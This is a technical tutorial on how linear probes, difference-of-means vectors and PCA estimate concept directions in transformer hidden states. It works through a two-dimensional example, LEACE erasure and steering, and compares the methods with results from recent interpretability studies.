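# Estimating concept subspaces in transformer hidden states with linear probes, PCA and ICA, and judging their agreement

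## Hidden states, concept subspaces and three ways to estimate them

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state. Interpretability researchers often report that a human concept such as tense, truth or sentiment corresponds to one or a few directions in the space of these vectors. They can estimate the directions by training a linear classifier on labelled examples (a linear probe), by principal component analysis (PCA) or by independent component analysis (ICA). When two of these methods give similar answers on the same data, researchers sometimes take the agreement as evidence that the structure is in the network and isn't an artefact of one method. The strength of this evidence depends on what each method computes, and the three compute quite different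 things.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Let h be a hidden state and d its number of coordinates, which the model's designers fix in advance. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 open models, with d ranging from 768 in the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers) to 5,120 in Mistral Small 3 (40 layers). Each hidden state belongs to one token at one layer, so anyone collecting them has to choose both. Saglam and colleagues used the state just before the model generates its first token, at a selection of the later layers. A study of tense might instead use the state at the verb.

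The hidden states of one token at successive layers are closely related, because each layer computes an update and adds it to the current state. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as r⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ⁽ˡ⁾, where Δ⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If one layer adds a vector for "plural" and a later one adds a vector for "past tense", both remain in the sum, and a later linear operation can still pick out either one as long as the two vectors don't lie along the same line.

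### The claim that concepts have linear representations

Additive updates make it natural to think of a hidden state h as a sum of meaningful parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states this idea formally as the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept present in the input has its own vector and h is the sum of those vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists evidence for the hypothesis, including vector offsets, as when "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", and linear probing, where a weighted sum of the coordinates of h is enough to predict a concept's value.

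*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white" pieces, but 99% when the labels were "my" and "your" pieces. A poor probe result can therefore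 mean that the experimenter chose the wrong labels.

The circle of weekdays also shows why a single direction may not be enough. A direction is a line through the origin, given by a vector whose length is ignored. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few vectors, and those vectors form a basis if none is redundant. For example, the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room. North and east form a basis for it, and so do north-east and north-west. Two methods can therefore return the same subspace even if their answers have no vector in common. Comparing vectors, ignoring length and sign, is equivalent to comparing subspaces only when the subspaces are one-dimensional.

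The linear subspace hypothesis is the claim that some linear subspace contains all of a model's information about a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states it this way and credits it to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The 2016 paper studied word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and ran PCA on the differences. One component explained most of the variance, far more than the leading component would for ten random vectors. They took this component as the gender direction, but allowed that a gender subspace might need more dimensions.

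Ten differences with a common component are good evidence for a shared direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction holds *all* the information about gender. Correlated features make that stronger claim harder to test. Guerner and colleagues give a toy example in which one axis of a two-dimensional space encodes whether a verb is singular or plural and the other encodes which verb it is. If "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, an observer can still recover grammatical number after the singular/plural axis is deleted, because it can be inferred from the verb's identity. The remaining axis still holds all 0.88 bits of the original information about number.

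### A model of a hidden state

A simple equation keeps these pieces apart:

h = m + z₁a₁ + … + zₖaₖ + n

Here m is the average hidden state, z₁ to zₖ are numbers that describe the concept's value for this example, a₁ to aₖ are fixed vectors, and n is nuisance variation, meaning everything else that makes hidden states differ, such as topic, length or wording. The concept subspace is the span of a₁ to aₖ. A binary concept needs only one term, with z equal to ½ for one class and −½ for the other, and weekdays arranged on a circle need two terms. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the same additive form as one of several distinct meanings of "linear representation". The form is an idealisation, and in particular it has no term for a concept that changes how the nuisance variables behave.

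Three summaries of the data recur in everything that follows, and for a binary concept they are easy to state. The difference of means δ is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other. The within-class covariance Σ is a d × d table of how the coordinates vary, singly and together, among examples with the same label. The total covariance T is the same table for all examples at once, labels ignored. If the two classes are equally common and have the same Σ, then

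T = Σ + ¼δδᵀ

where δδᵀ is the table of products of δ's coordinates. In words, the total variance along any direction is the variance inside the classes plus a quarter of the squared gap between the class means, measured along that direction. T thus mixes the concept with the nuisance, and nothing in T alone marks which part is which.

When z is ±½, δ equals the concept's vector a if the nuisance variation has the same mean in both classes, which it often doesn't. For example, if the past-tense sentences in a dataset happen to be longer than the present-tense ones, δ contains the effect of length as well as tense.

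### Reading and writing directions

A person can weigh a restless cat by standing on a bathroom scale while holding it, standing on the scale again without it, and subtracting the second reading from the first. If the cat gains a kilogram, only the first reading goes up.

The coefficients that recover the cat's weight from the two weighings are (1, −1), but a change in the cat's weight moves the data along (1, 0). The first vector is a reading direction, whose dot product with a hidden state gives a concept score. The second is a writing direction, along which the hidden state moves when the concept changes, as with the vectors a₁ to aₖ above. The cat does not affect the second weighing, which appears in the reading direction only because it is needed to subtract the person's weight.

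The distinction comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the two vectors filters and patterns. In the paper's example, a heartbeat takes the place of the person on the scale. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. A good classifier puts large weights on both sensors. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used those weights to locate the source of the brain signal could cut in the wrong place.

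The weights of a linear probe form a reading direction, which generally differs from δ because the weights also cancel nuisance variation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give this as their reason for altering a model's hidden states with vectors built from class means, although they had already trained probes on the same distinction.

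Reading and writing directions are both lists of d numbers, so they are easy to confuse, but Yao and colleagues point out that they respond in opposite ways to a change of coordinates. If the first weighing switches from kilograms to pounds while the second stays in kilograms, the cat's effect on the first number grows by a factor of 2.2. That entry of the writing direction grows by the same factor, and the corresponding entry of the reading direction has to shrink by it to give the same answer in kilograms. The cosine between a probe's weights and a difference of means therefore depends on the units of the coordinates, and reporting it assumes that the network's own units are the right ones.

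The same distinction applies to a theoretical argument for linear representations by Saurez and colleagues. They prove that if a later part of a transformer decodes a feature through a linear map, the information relevant to that readout lies in a subspace that stays the same in every context. Because the proof constructs this subspace from the readout vector, it establishes a constant direction for reading the feature, but not that every text expressing the feature moves the hidden state along that direction. For that claim, they rely on a further result about tokens, that the hidden state of "France" itself points along the direction for France, and on experiments in which the hidden states of class names mostly aligned better with examples of their own class than with examples of others.

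### What each method looks for

A linear probe finds the direction that best predicts the labels. PCA finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. ICA finds the directions along which the distribution of the hidden states is least Gaussian.

Only the first of these objectives depends on the concept. In their ordinary form, PCA and ICA take hidden states without labels, so someone must decide afterwards which of the resulting components, if any, represents tense. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) leaves PCA out of its comparison of estimators because a researcher can't direct an unsupervised method at a given concept, even though the method may find an interpretable subspace.

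Hidden states can also have high-variance directions and be easy to classify without the two properties being closely related. Saglam and colleagues ran PCA and a linear classifier on hidden states from abstracts of scientific papers. Within a single topic, a small share of the principal components, often under 10% of d, accounted for at least 90% of the variance. The classifier perfectly separated all 15 pairs of topics in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But the variance figures are for single topics and the classifier compares two, so these results don't show that the directions with the most variance are the ones that separate physics from biology.

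### A two-dimensional example

We can compare the three methods on the same data with an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the concept has two equally common classes, such as past and present tense. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the hidden states are Gaussian, with variance 1 in each coordinate and covariance 0.9 between them.

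| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference of means δ | (2, 0) |
| Within-class covariance Σ | rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) |
| Total covariance T | rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) |

Plotted, the two classes form narrow ellipses tilted at 45 degrees, one shifted horizontally from the other. Tense moves only the first coordinate, so the writing direction is (1, 0) by construction. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't predict the label on its own. But it is positively correlated with the nuisance part of the first coordinate, much as the person's weight enters both readings of the scale. Guessing the class from the sign of the first coordinate alone is right about 84% of the time.

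Real hidden states are harder to analyze than this example. They have thousands of coordinates, their distributions are not exactly Gaussian, and researchers must estimate δ, Σ and T from a finite sample. The largest difference is that the right answer is known in advance only in the example.

### Why researchers compare the methods

Nobody knows the true directions for tense or truth in Llama. Naowarat and colleagues note that the usual machine-learning measures of how well a representation separates its factors assume that the true factors are known, which they are not for complex human concepts learned from natural data.

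More than one subspace can predict a concept well, so predictive accuracy alone can't identify the concept's subspace. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for gender in BERT, an older text model, once with a linear classifier and once with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Gender was as easy to decode from either subspace as from the full hidden state. But a good deal of information about gender remained outside the classifier's subspace, while almost none remained outside LEACE's.

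Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a sharper conflict in a small transformer. They fitted one plane by ordinary least squares and another by a method that chooses directions according to how the network's output responds to changes in the hidden state along them. The least-squares plane predicted the target with the smaller error, but changing the hidden state along it barely affected the output. The larger of the two principal angles between the planes was 89.8°. Principal angles are the ordered angles between two subspaces, and they are all zero when one subspace contains the other. Adding a penalty on large weights brought the least-squares plane to within 28.9° of the other.

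Researchers have no true subspace to check their estimates against, so they compare the estimates with each other. For example, Saurez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders recover features aligned with the directions of class tokens. These networks learn to rebuild hidden states from a few active components and need no class labels. Saurez and colleagues take the alignment as validation that both methods find the same underlying structure. This inference is reasonable if the methods could easily have disagreed, but much weaker if both would have produced that direction from the same hidden states even if it had nothing to do with the concept.

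## Fitting a linear probe and reading off a direction

For a binary concept, the common ways to calculate a direction from labelled hidden states are equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to multiplying the difference between the class means, δ, by a matrix. The simplest method omits the matrix and uses δ itself. Multiplying δ by the inverse of the within-class covariance gives the weights of the best linear classifier, which can lie at a large angle to δ. The direction of a trained probe depends on its regularisation, the units of the coordinates and the number of examples.

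### The difference of means

The simplest probe uses δ as its reading direction and gives a new hidden state h the concept score δᵀh. It predicts the class by comparing this score with a threshold halfway between the two classes' mean scores.

δ also solves a least-squares problem, though one that runs in the opposite direction from classification. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, a study of concept directions in image classifiers, predict each hidden state from its label z:

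minimise the average of ‖h − b − za‖² over a and b

The solution is a = cov(h, z)/var(z), which equals δ when z is ½ for one class and −½ for the other. Each coordinate of a depends only on the same coordinate of h, so correlations between coordinates don't affect it. In the running example, the score depends only on the first coordinate, so its accuracy is 84.1%.

### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

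Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for weights w that separate the classes' scores as widely as possible relative to the spread within each class:

maximise (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the mean scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores inside a class. At the maximum the derivative is zero, which requires Σw to be a multiple of δ. The length of w doesn't affect the ratio, so we can take

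w = Σ⁻¹δ

If the classes are equally common and Gaussian with the same Σ, no other classifier is more accurate than this one, including nonlinear ones.

In the running example, Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from δ. The negative weight may look odd, since the second coordinate has the same distribution in both tenses. To see where it comes from, write the coordinates as h₁ = ±1 + n₁ and h₂ = n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the nuisance parts. They have variance 1 and covariance 0.9, so the best linear guess at n₁ from n₂ is 0.9n₂. Subtracting this guess from the first coordinate gives

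h₁ − 0.9h₂ = ±1 + (n₁ − 0.9n₂)

The class means are still at 1 and −1, but the nuisance variance has fallen from 1 to 0.19. Each mean is now 2.29 standard deviations from the threshold instead of 1, so accuracy rises from 84.1% to 98.9%. The second coordinate lets the probe subtract most of the nuisance, just as weighing the person without the cat lets you subtract the person's weight.

The same thing happens in d dimensions. The eigenvectors of Σ give axes along which the nuisance variation is uncorrelated. Along each axis, the component of w is the component of δ divided by the nuisance variance. A good classifier therefore puts large weights on directions with little nuisance variance. In the example, the axes are (1, 1), with variance 1.9, and (1, −1), with variance 0.1. δ has equal components along both, so the component of w along the second is 19 times as large as the component along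 the first. w and δ are parallel only if the variance is the same along every axis on which δ has a component.

The angle between δ and the discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ, depends on how unequal the variances are, not on how far apart the classes are. If δ were 100 times longer, the classes would hardly ever overlap, but the discriminant would still be 42 degrees away from δ. If κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, the cosine of the angle can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), so a cosine of 0.30 requires a κ of at least about 42. The cosine can't reach zero, which matters for the argument about interventions below.

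### From weights back to a pattern

Haufe and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between filters and patterns, also give a way to convert the first into the second:

pattern = Cov(h)w

Cov(h) is the total covariance T. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so the pattern shows which coordinates rise and fall with the score, whatever their weights. In the example, multiplying T by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0). The second entry is zero because the second coordinate's covariance with h₁ equals 0.9 times its own variance.

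This works for any discriminant. Substituting T = Σ + ¼δδᵀ gives

TΣ⁻¹δ = (1 + ¼δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)δ

which is δ times a number. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive the identity for classes of any relative size. For a binary concept, then, converting the ideal weights only recovers what subtracting the class means would have given directly.

### Ridge and logistic regression

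Ridge regression predicts the label from the hidden state and adds a penalty on long weight vectors:

minimise the average of (z − b − wᵀh)² + λ‖w‖² over w and b

With balanced classes, the solution is w = ¼(T + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. This has the same direction as (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, because T and Σ differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ. The penalty is therefore equivalent to adding λ to the variance in every direction. At λ = 0, the weights lie along the discriminant. When λ is much larger than all the variances, the sum of variance and λ is nearly the same in every direction, so the weights point nearly along δ.

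In the example the ridge weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9):

| Penalty λ | Angle between weights and δ | Accuracy | Angle between pattern and δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0° | 98.9% | 0° |
| 1 | 24.2° | 94.5% | 15.8° |
| 10 | 4.7° | 86.0% | 23.0° |
| very large | 0° | 84.1% | 24.2° |

Haufe's formula returns δ only if the weights are close to the unpenalised optimum. When the penalty is strong, the weights already point along δ, and multiplying them by T turns them away from δ, as the last column shows.

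Logistic regression models the probability of the positive class as p = 1/(1 + e^(−wᵀh − b)) and minimises the average of −log(probability of the correct label), usually with a penalty (α/2)‖w‖². In a large sample from Gaussian classes with the same Σ, the unpenalised weights point in the LDA direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that logistic regression may separate the classes better than δ because it learns from all the training examples instead of only the class centres.

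There is no closed formula for w, but at the minimum it satisfies

w = (1/αn) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

where the sum runs over the n examples and yᵢ is 1 or 0. If the penalty doesn't apply to b, the factors yᵢ − pᵢ add up to zero. This makes w a multiple of a difference between two weighted class averages, in which each example counts in proportion to the probability the probe gives to the wrong label. If all the examples are equally hard, the result is exactly the sample δ. That happens under a very strong penalty, when every p is close to ½. With a weak penalty the examples near the boundary dominate, and w can move a long way from δ.

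### Units and standardisation

Whether a penalty λ is strong or weak depends on the variance of the coordinates. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A λ of 1 is therefore strong in the first model and negligible in the second. Sadeghi and Becker report λ as a multiple of this average variance so that the values are comparable.

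Changing the units in the running example has the same effect. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate by 10. The best classifier makes the same predictions and is still 98.9% accurate, but its weights are now proportional to (1, −0.09), which is 5 degrees from δ. A ridge penalty of 1 reduced accuracy by more than four points in the old units, but now barely reduces it.

Many researchers standardise the hidden states before fitting the probe. They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then divide the fitted weights by the standard deviations to return to the original coordinates. This changes the result only if the fit includes a penalty. As λ grows, the direction of the weights in standardised coordinates approaches the standardised difference of means, which in the original coordinates is δ with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance. Strong regularisation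 therefore gives the difference of means only in the coordinates where the penalty is applied.

There are good reasons to standardise anyway. Mehrafarin and Konstas did it so that the penalty would apply equally to all coordinates and a few with high variance wouldn't dominate the probe. Pahde and colleagues found that scaling the features brought classifier weights closer to the true concept direction, although δ was still closer. But standardising equalises only the variances of individual coordinates and doesn't remove the correlations between them, so training can still favour weights that cancel nuisance variation.

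### More coordinates than examples

Hidden states often have more coordinates than a study has labelled examples. The estimated Σ then has no inverse, because the training examples within each class don't vary along some directions. The probe's weights also aren't unique, because adding a vector perpendicular to every training example to w leaves all the training scores unchanged. But it can change the score of a new example by any amount.

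The data therefore can't determine w, so the result depends on the fitting procedure. Sadeghi and Becker describe two cases in which the classes are separable. As its penalty goes to zero, a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. As λ goes to zero, the regularised LDA weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ approach the direction of the component of δ orthogonal to the span of the within-class deviations, which gives all training examples of a class the same score. Both directions can separate the training classes perfectly, but neither is the population's Σ⁻¹δ.

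Even with more examples than coordinates, low-variance directions make the weights noisy. With 1,000 balanced examples and a direction of variance 0.0001 that is unrelated to the concept, the estimated class means will typically differ by about 0.0006 along it by chance. This adds almost nothing to the error in δ, but LDA divides by the variance, so the direction gets a weight of about 6, while a useful direction with variance 1 and a class gap of 1 gets a weight of 1. The spurious weight does little harm to accuracy, since hidden states barely vary along that direction, but it can ruin a comparison of directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the hidden states in its experiments have 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimensionality below 100, and that the thousands of remaining dimensions can hide real alignment between probes.

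In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured how reproducible the two kinds of direction are with few examples. They wrote pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba, divided 15 of the topics into halves of 28 and 32 pairs, and estimated a sentiment direction from each half. The two estimates of δ agreed better than the two sets of logistic weights in all 23 eligible combinations of model, language and token-pooling method. In 17 of them, the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

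δ wasn't always reproducible, however. With native texts and hidden states from the last token, its cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the worst case, a Gemma 4 model reading Yoruba, a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of the test messages correctly. A probe that beats chance is thus weak evidence that anyone has pinned down a direction.

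### More than two classes

A probe for K classes has K weight vectors, which form the rows of a K × d matrix W, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change any prediction, so we first subtract the average row from each row. The resulting rows span at most K − 1 dimensions, which is six for the days of the week.

A singular value decomposition (SVD) then reduces W to a smaller subspace. It factors W as USVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions in hidden-state space and the diagonal of S gives a size for each. The first k columns of V span the k-dimensional subspace that keeps the most of the rows' total squared length. Applying the same procedure to the K class means, minus their overall average, gives a multiclass counterpart of δ. In LDA, Σ⁻¹ relates the two as before, so the subspace from W estimates a reading subspace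 and the one from the class means estimates a writing subspace.

If we keep all K − 1 dimensions, the SVD changes only the basis. If we keep fewer, the ranking matters, and it depends more on the length of the weights than on how well each direction separates the classes. Suppose the classes differ by 2 along direction A, where the within-class variance is 1, and by 0.2 along direction B, where it is 0.01. The gap is two standard deviations in both cases, so A and B are equally useful. But the LDA weights are 2 along A and 20 along B, so if we keep one dimension, it will be B. Multiplying W by the square root of T before the SVD makes A and B tie, because it ranks directions by how much they change the scores on real data.

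### LEACE

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. EleutherAI, the research group whose members developed it, describe its central result for a binary concept: to erase all linearly available information, it is both necessary and sufficient to neutralise the span of δ. Among the linear edits that do this, LEACE makes the smallest change to the hidden states on average, measured by squared distance. For two classes the edit is

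h′ = h − δ · [δᵀT⁻¹(h − m)] / [δᵀT⁻¹δ]

where m is the average hidden state. The bracket on top is a concept score whose weights are T⁻¹δ, and T⁻¹δ has the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ. So LEACE uses the discriminant to estimate how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along δ. The concept subspace it gives is the line through δ.

In the example, LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.9h₂, h₂). It keeps the part of h₁ that is predictable from h₂ and removes the rest, including tense. The mean squared change is 1.19, compared with 2 for setting h₁ to zero.

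Deleting the discriminant direction itself works much less well. If we project out (1, −0.9), the class means still differ, and a new probe on what remains is right about 69% of the time. This may be why Naowarat and colleagues found so much gender information outside their classifier's subspace and almost none outside LEACE's. LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the data used to compute δ and T, so some information can remain in unseen examples.

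### Weights, patterns and means in real networks

Pahde and colleagues obtained a true direction for image classifiers by making pairs of images with and without a concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated artificial birds whose species depended on one body part. They then compared the true direction with δ and with the weights of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin. At all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 networks they tested, and for all three datasets, δ was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights separated the classes better. The true direction here is a writing direction, so the result isn't evidence against using classifier weights to read the concept.

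Mehrafarin and Konstas made a similar comparison in language models, though without a known answer to check against. They took hidden states from a chain of reasoning and labeled each by whether inserting it into a run without reasoning led the model to the correct answer. They trained 150 logistic probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. For each probe they calculated the weights w, the pattern Cov(h)w and the difference of means on the probe's training states.

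| Median cosine over probes | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Weights, least similar pair of five versions | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Difference of means, least similar pair of five versions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The procedure makes the 0.99 in the first row nearly inevitable, so it is not strong confirmation. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the weights satisfy T̂w = ¼δ̂, where the hats mark estimates from the training data. The pattern is then proportional to δ̂ by definition, even if the labels are meaningless. A lightly penalised logistic probe behaves in much the same way. The 0.99 is some evidence that the penalties were light, because a heavy penalty would tend to pull the pattern away from δ.

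The lower two rows measure stability. Each of a probe's five versions left out one fifth of the questions, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. A cosine of 0.82 is low for such a large overlap. If each weight vector is a stable part plus sampling noise, and the noise is an average of independent contributions from the folds, then two versions have a cosine of 1 − ¼f, where f is the noise's share of the squared length. A cosine of 0.82 implies that f is about 0.7. Without the noise, the cosine between the weights and δ would rise from 0.30 to about 0.57 in Llama and, similarly, from 0.23 to about 0.38 in Qwen. This rough calculation probably overstates the noise, since it uses the least similar pair and Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty separately for each version. Still, it suggests that cancellation isn't the only reason for the low cosines with δ.

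In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They prompted models to answer honestly or dishonestly, and compassionately or dismissively, and compared logistic weights with δ at every layer. The mean cosines for compassion were 0.99 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 in Qwen 3.6 27B, and those for honesty were 0.94 and 0.80, respectively.

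Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap: when the classes are harder to separate, the decision boundary rotates to improve accuracy. The explanation fits the order of their results. It also fits the contrast with Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose classes overlapped far more. Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, since moving Gaussian classes closer together or further apart leaves the direction of Σ⁻¹δ unchanged. It has to work through the penalty or the small number of examples, and the two studies differ in both:

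- **Number of examples.** Herbster and colleagues had 50 scenarios or prompts per trait, far fewer than the models' thousands of coordinates. If the examples of each class are about equally hard, the logistic weights are close to the sample δ. The per-task figures in Mehrafarin and Konstas imply roughly 5,000 to 150,000 balanced training states for a Llama probe, more than the model's 4,096 coordinates. That is enough to learn some of the nuisance correlations.
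- **Penalty.** Herbster and colleagues used one fixed setting throughout. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose among eight penalties by the AUROC on held-out questions, which favours a light penalty whenever cancelling nuisance variation improves prediction.
- **Averaging.** Herbster and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a response. This removes much of the variation between tokens and makes any fixed penalty stronger relative to what remains. Mehrafarin and Konstas used the states of single tokens.
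- **Standardisation.** Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised the coordinates, whereas Herbster and colleagues describe fitting the classifier to the averaged states themselves. Standardising matters only in combination with a penalty, so it probably explains little here if the penalties were light.

The number of examples seems the most likely main cause, with averaging and the penalty adding to it, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this. An easy test would be to refit probes to one set of hidden states with different sample sizes and penalties, with and without standardising. It would also help to shuffle each coordinate separately among the examples of a class, which keeps the class means and the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between coordinates. If the cosine between the weights and δ rises sharply after refitting to the shuffled data, the original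 probe was cancelling correlated nuisance variation.

Whatever the cause, the high cosines are weak evidence about the network. Both directions were estimated from the same small sample, so sampling noise that shifted δ would have shifted the probe weights with it.

### Is the difference of means the safest direction for interventions?

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states as it runs to change its output. Choosing the vector would be easy if a researcher knew exactly how the later layers compute the concept from the hidden state h. For a linear readout βᵀh + α, a vector of fixed length has the largest effect when it points along β. But β is unknown, and the network may use a concept that only resembles the one in the labels.

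EleutherAI argue for δ under this uncertainty. Their argument assumes that the network's readout is linear and predicts the researcher's labels better than the best constant guess. It also assumes that the loss is convex and falls as the score moves toward the correct label, which is true of the usual classification losses.

We first show that every such readout satisfies βᵀδ > 0. Suppose one didn't. Then the average score of the positive examples would be no higher than that of the negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each example's score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since this moves the positive scores up and the negative scores down, or leaves them in place. Every example now has the same score, so the original readout was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts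 the assumption.

Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and shifting. So δ is the only steering direction that moves every such readout the right way, because a steering vector u with any component perpendicular to δ moves at least one of them the wrong way.

In the running example, suppose the network reads tense with β = (1, 2). Then βᵀδ = 2, so the readout is eligible. A step along δ raises its score, but a step along the discriminant (1, −0.9) lowers it, since 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

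The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and the size can be arbitrarily small. The worst case also includes some very poor readouts, such as β = (1, 2), which predicts tense with only 63% accuracy. If the network's readout matches the best classifier, a step of length 1 along the discriminant changes the score by 1.35, compared with 1 along δ. The argument also doesn't account for side effects on the rest of the model's behaviour, and it holds only if the labels are unbiased enough for the network's own readout to predict them.

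Experiments mostly favour δ for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tried a range of directions between the discriminant and δ in three models, scaling each step so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best probe was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than δ, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

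## Running principal component analysis and choosing what to decompose

The probes in the previous section all start from δ, whereas PCA starts from a covariance matrix, and δ may account for only a small part of it. The first component of a set of hidden states is close to the concept direction only if the concept causes more variance than anything else. Researchers can make this more likely by decomposing something other than raw hidden states, such as class means or the differences between paired prompts. Each choice changes what PCA estimates, and one popular choice subtracts δ before running PCA.

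### How PCA works

Take n hidden states, subtract their average m from each, and calculate the total covariance T, which is the average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ. The variance of the hidden states along a unit vector u is uᵀTu. The first principal component is the u that makes this variance as large as possible. At the maximum,

Tu = λu

so u is an eigenvector of T, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. The second component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so dividing one of them by the sum gives the share of variance that its component explains. With fewer examples than coordinates, at most n − 1 components have any variance at all.

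The sign of a principal component u is arbitrary, because the hidden states have the same variance along u and −u. If a component tracks tense, we need labeled examples to tell which end is the past tense.

Multiplying a principal component u by T gives λu, which points in the same direction, so the component is also its own pattern. Haufe and colleagues' conversion therefore can't correct a component that points the wrong way.

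### The first component of the running example

In the running example, T has eigenvalues 2.53 and 0.47, and the first component is proportional to (0.9, 0.53), which is 30.5 degrees from δ. The best probe, (1, −0.9), is on the other side of δ, 72.5 degrees from the component.

The first principal component and the probe direction fall on opposite sides because of nuisance variation, which spreads the hidden states along (1, 1) within each class. PCA maximizes variance, so its first component tilts toward (1, 1), while the probe tilts away from it to cancel that variation. Classifying by the first component is 74.0% accurate, compared with 84.1% for δ and 98.9% for the probe.

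The second component does better, although it explains only 16% of the variance. It classifies correctly 86.4% of the time and lies 17.5 degrees from the probe. Keeping only the first component because it explains 84% of the variance would discard the more useful one.

Unlike the discriminant, the first component depends on how far apart the classes are. If the gap between the class means grows from 2 to 4, the angle to δ falls from 30.5 to 12.1 degrees, and at a gap of 10 it is 2.1 degrees. It also depends on how common each class is. If a share p of the examples belongs to one class, then

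T = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

and the weight on δδᵀ falls from 0.25 for balanced classes to 0.09 when p is 10%. In the example this moves the first component to 39.3 degrees from δ, although nothing about the network has changed.

The choice of units matters even more. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 does not change the best classifier's accuracy, but it moves the first component to 84.8 degrees from δ and reduces that component's accuracy to 50.4%. Standardising the coordinates prevents this failure, but it replaces the network's units with ones that depend on the dataset.

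### When PCA, the discriminant and δ coincide

All three directions are the same under two conditions. First, δ has to be an eigenvector of Σ, which means that the nuisance variation along δ is uncorrelated with the nuisance variation perpendicular to it. If s is the nuisance variance along δ, then Σδ = sδ, so Σ⁻¹δ is a multiple of δ. It also follows that

Tδ = (s + ¼‖δ‖²)δ

which makes δ a principal component, though not necessarily the first. The second condition is that s + ¼‖δ‖² is larger than the variance along every perpendicular direction.

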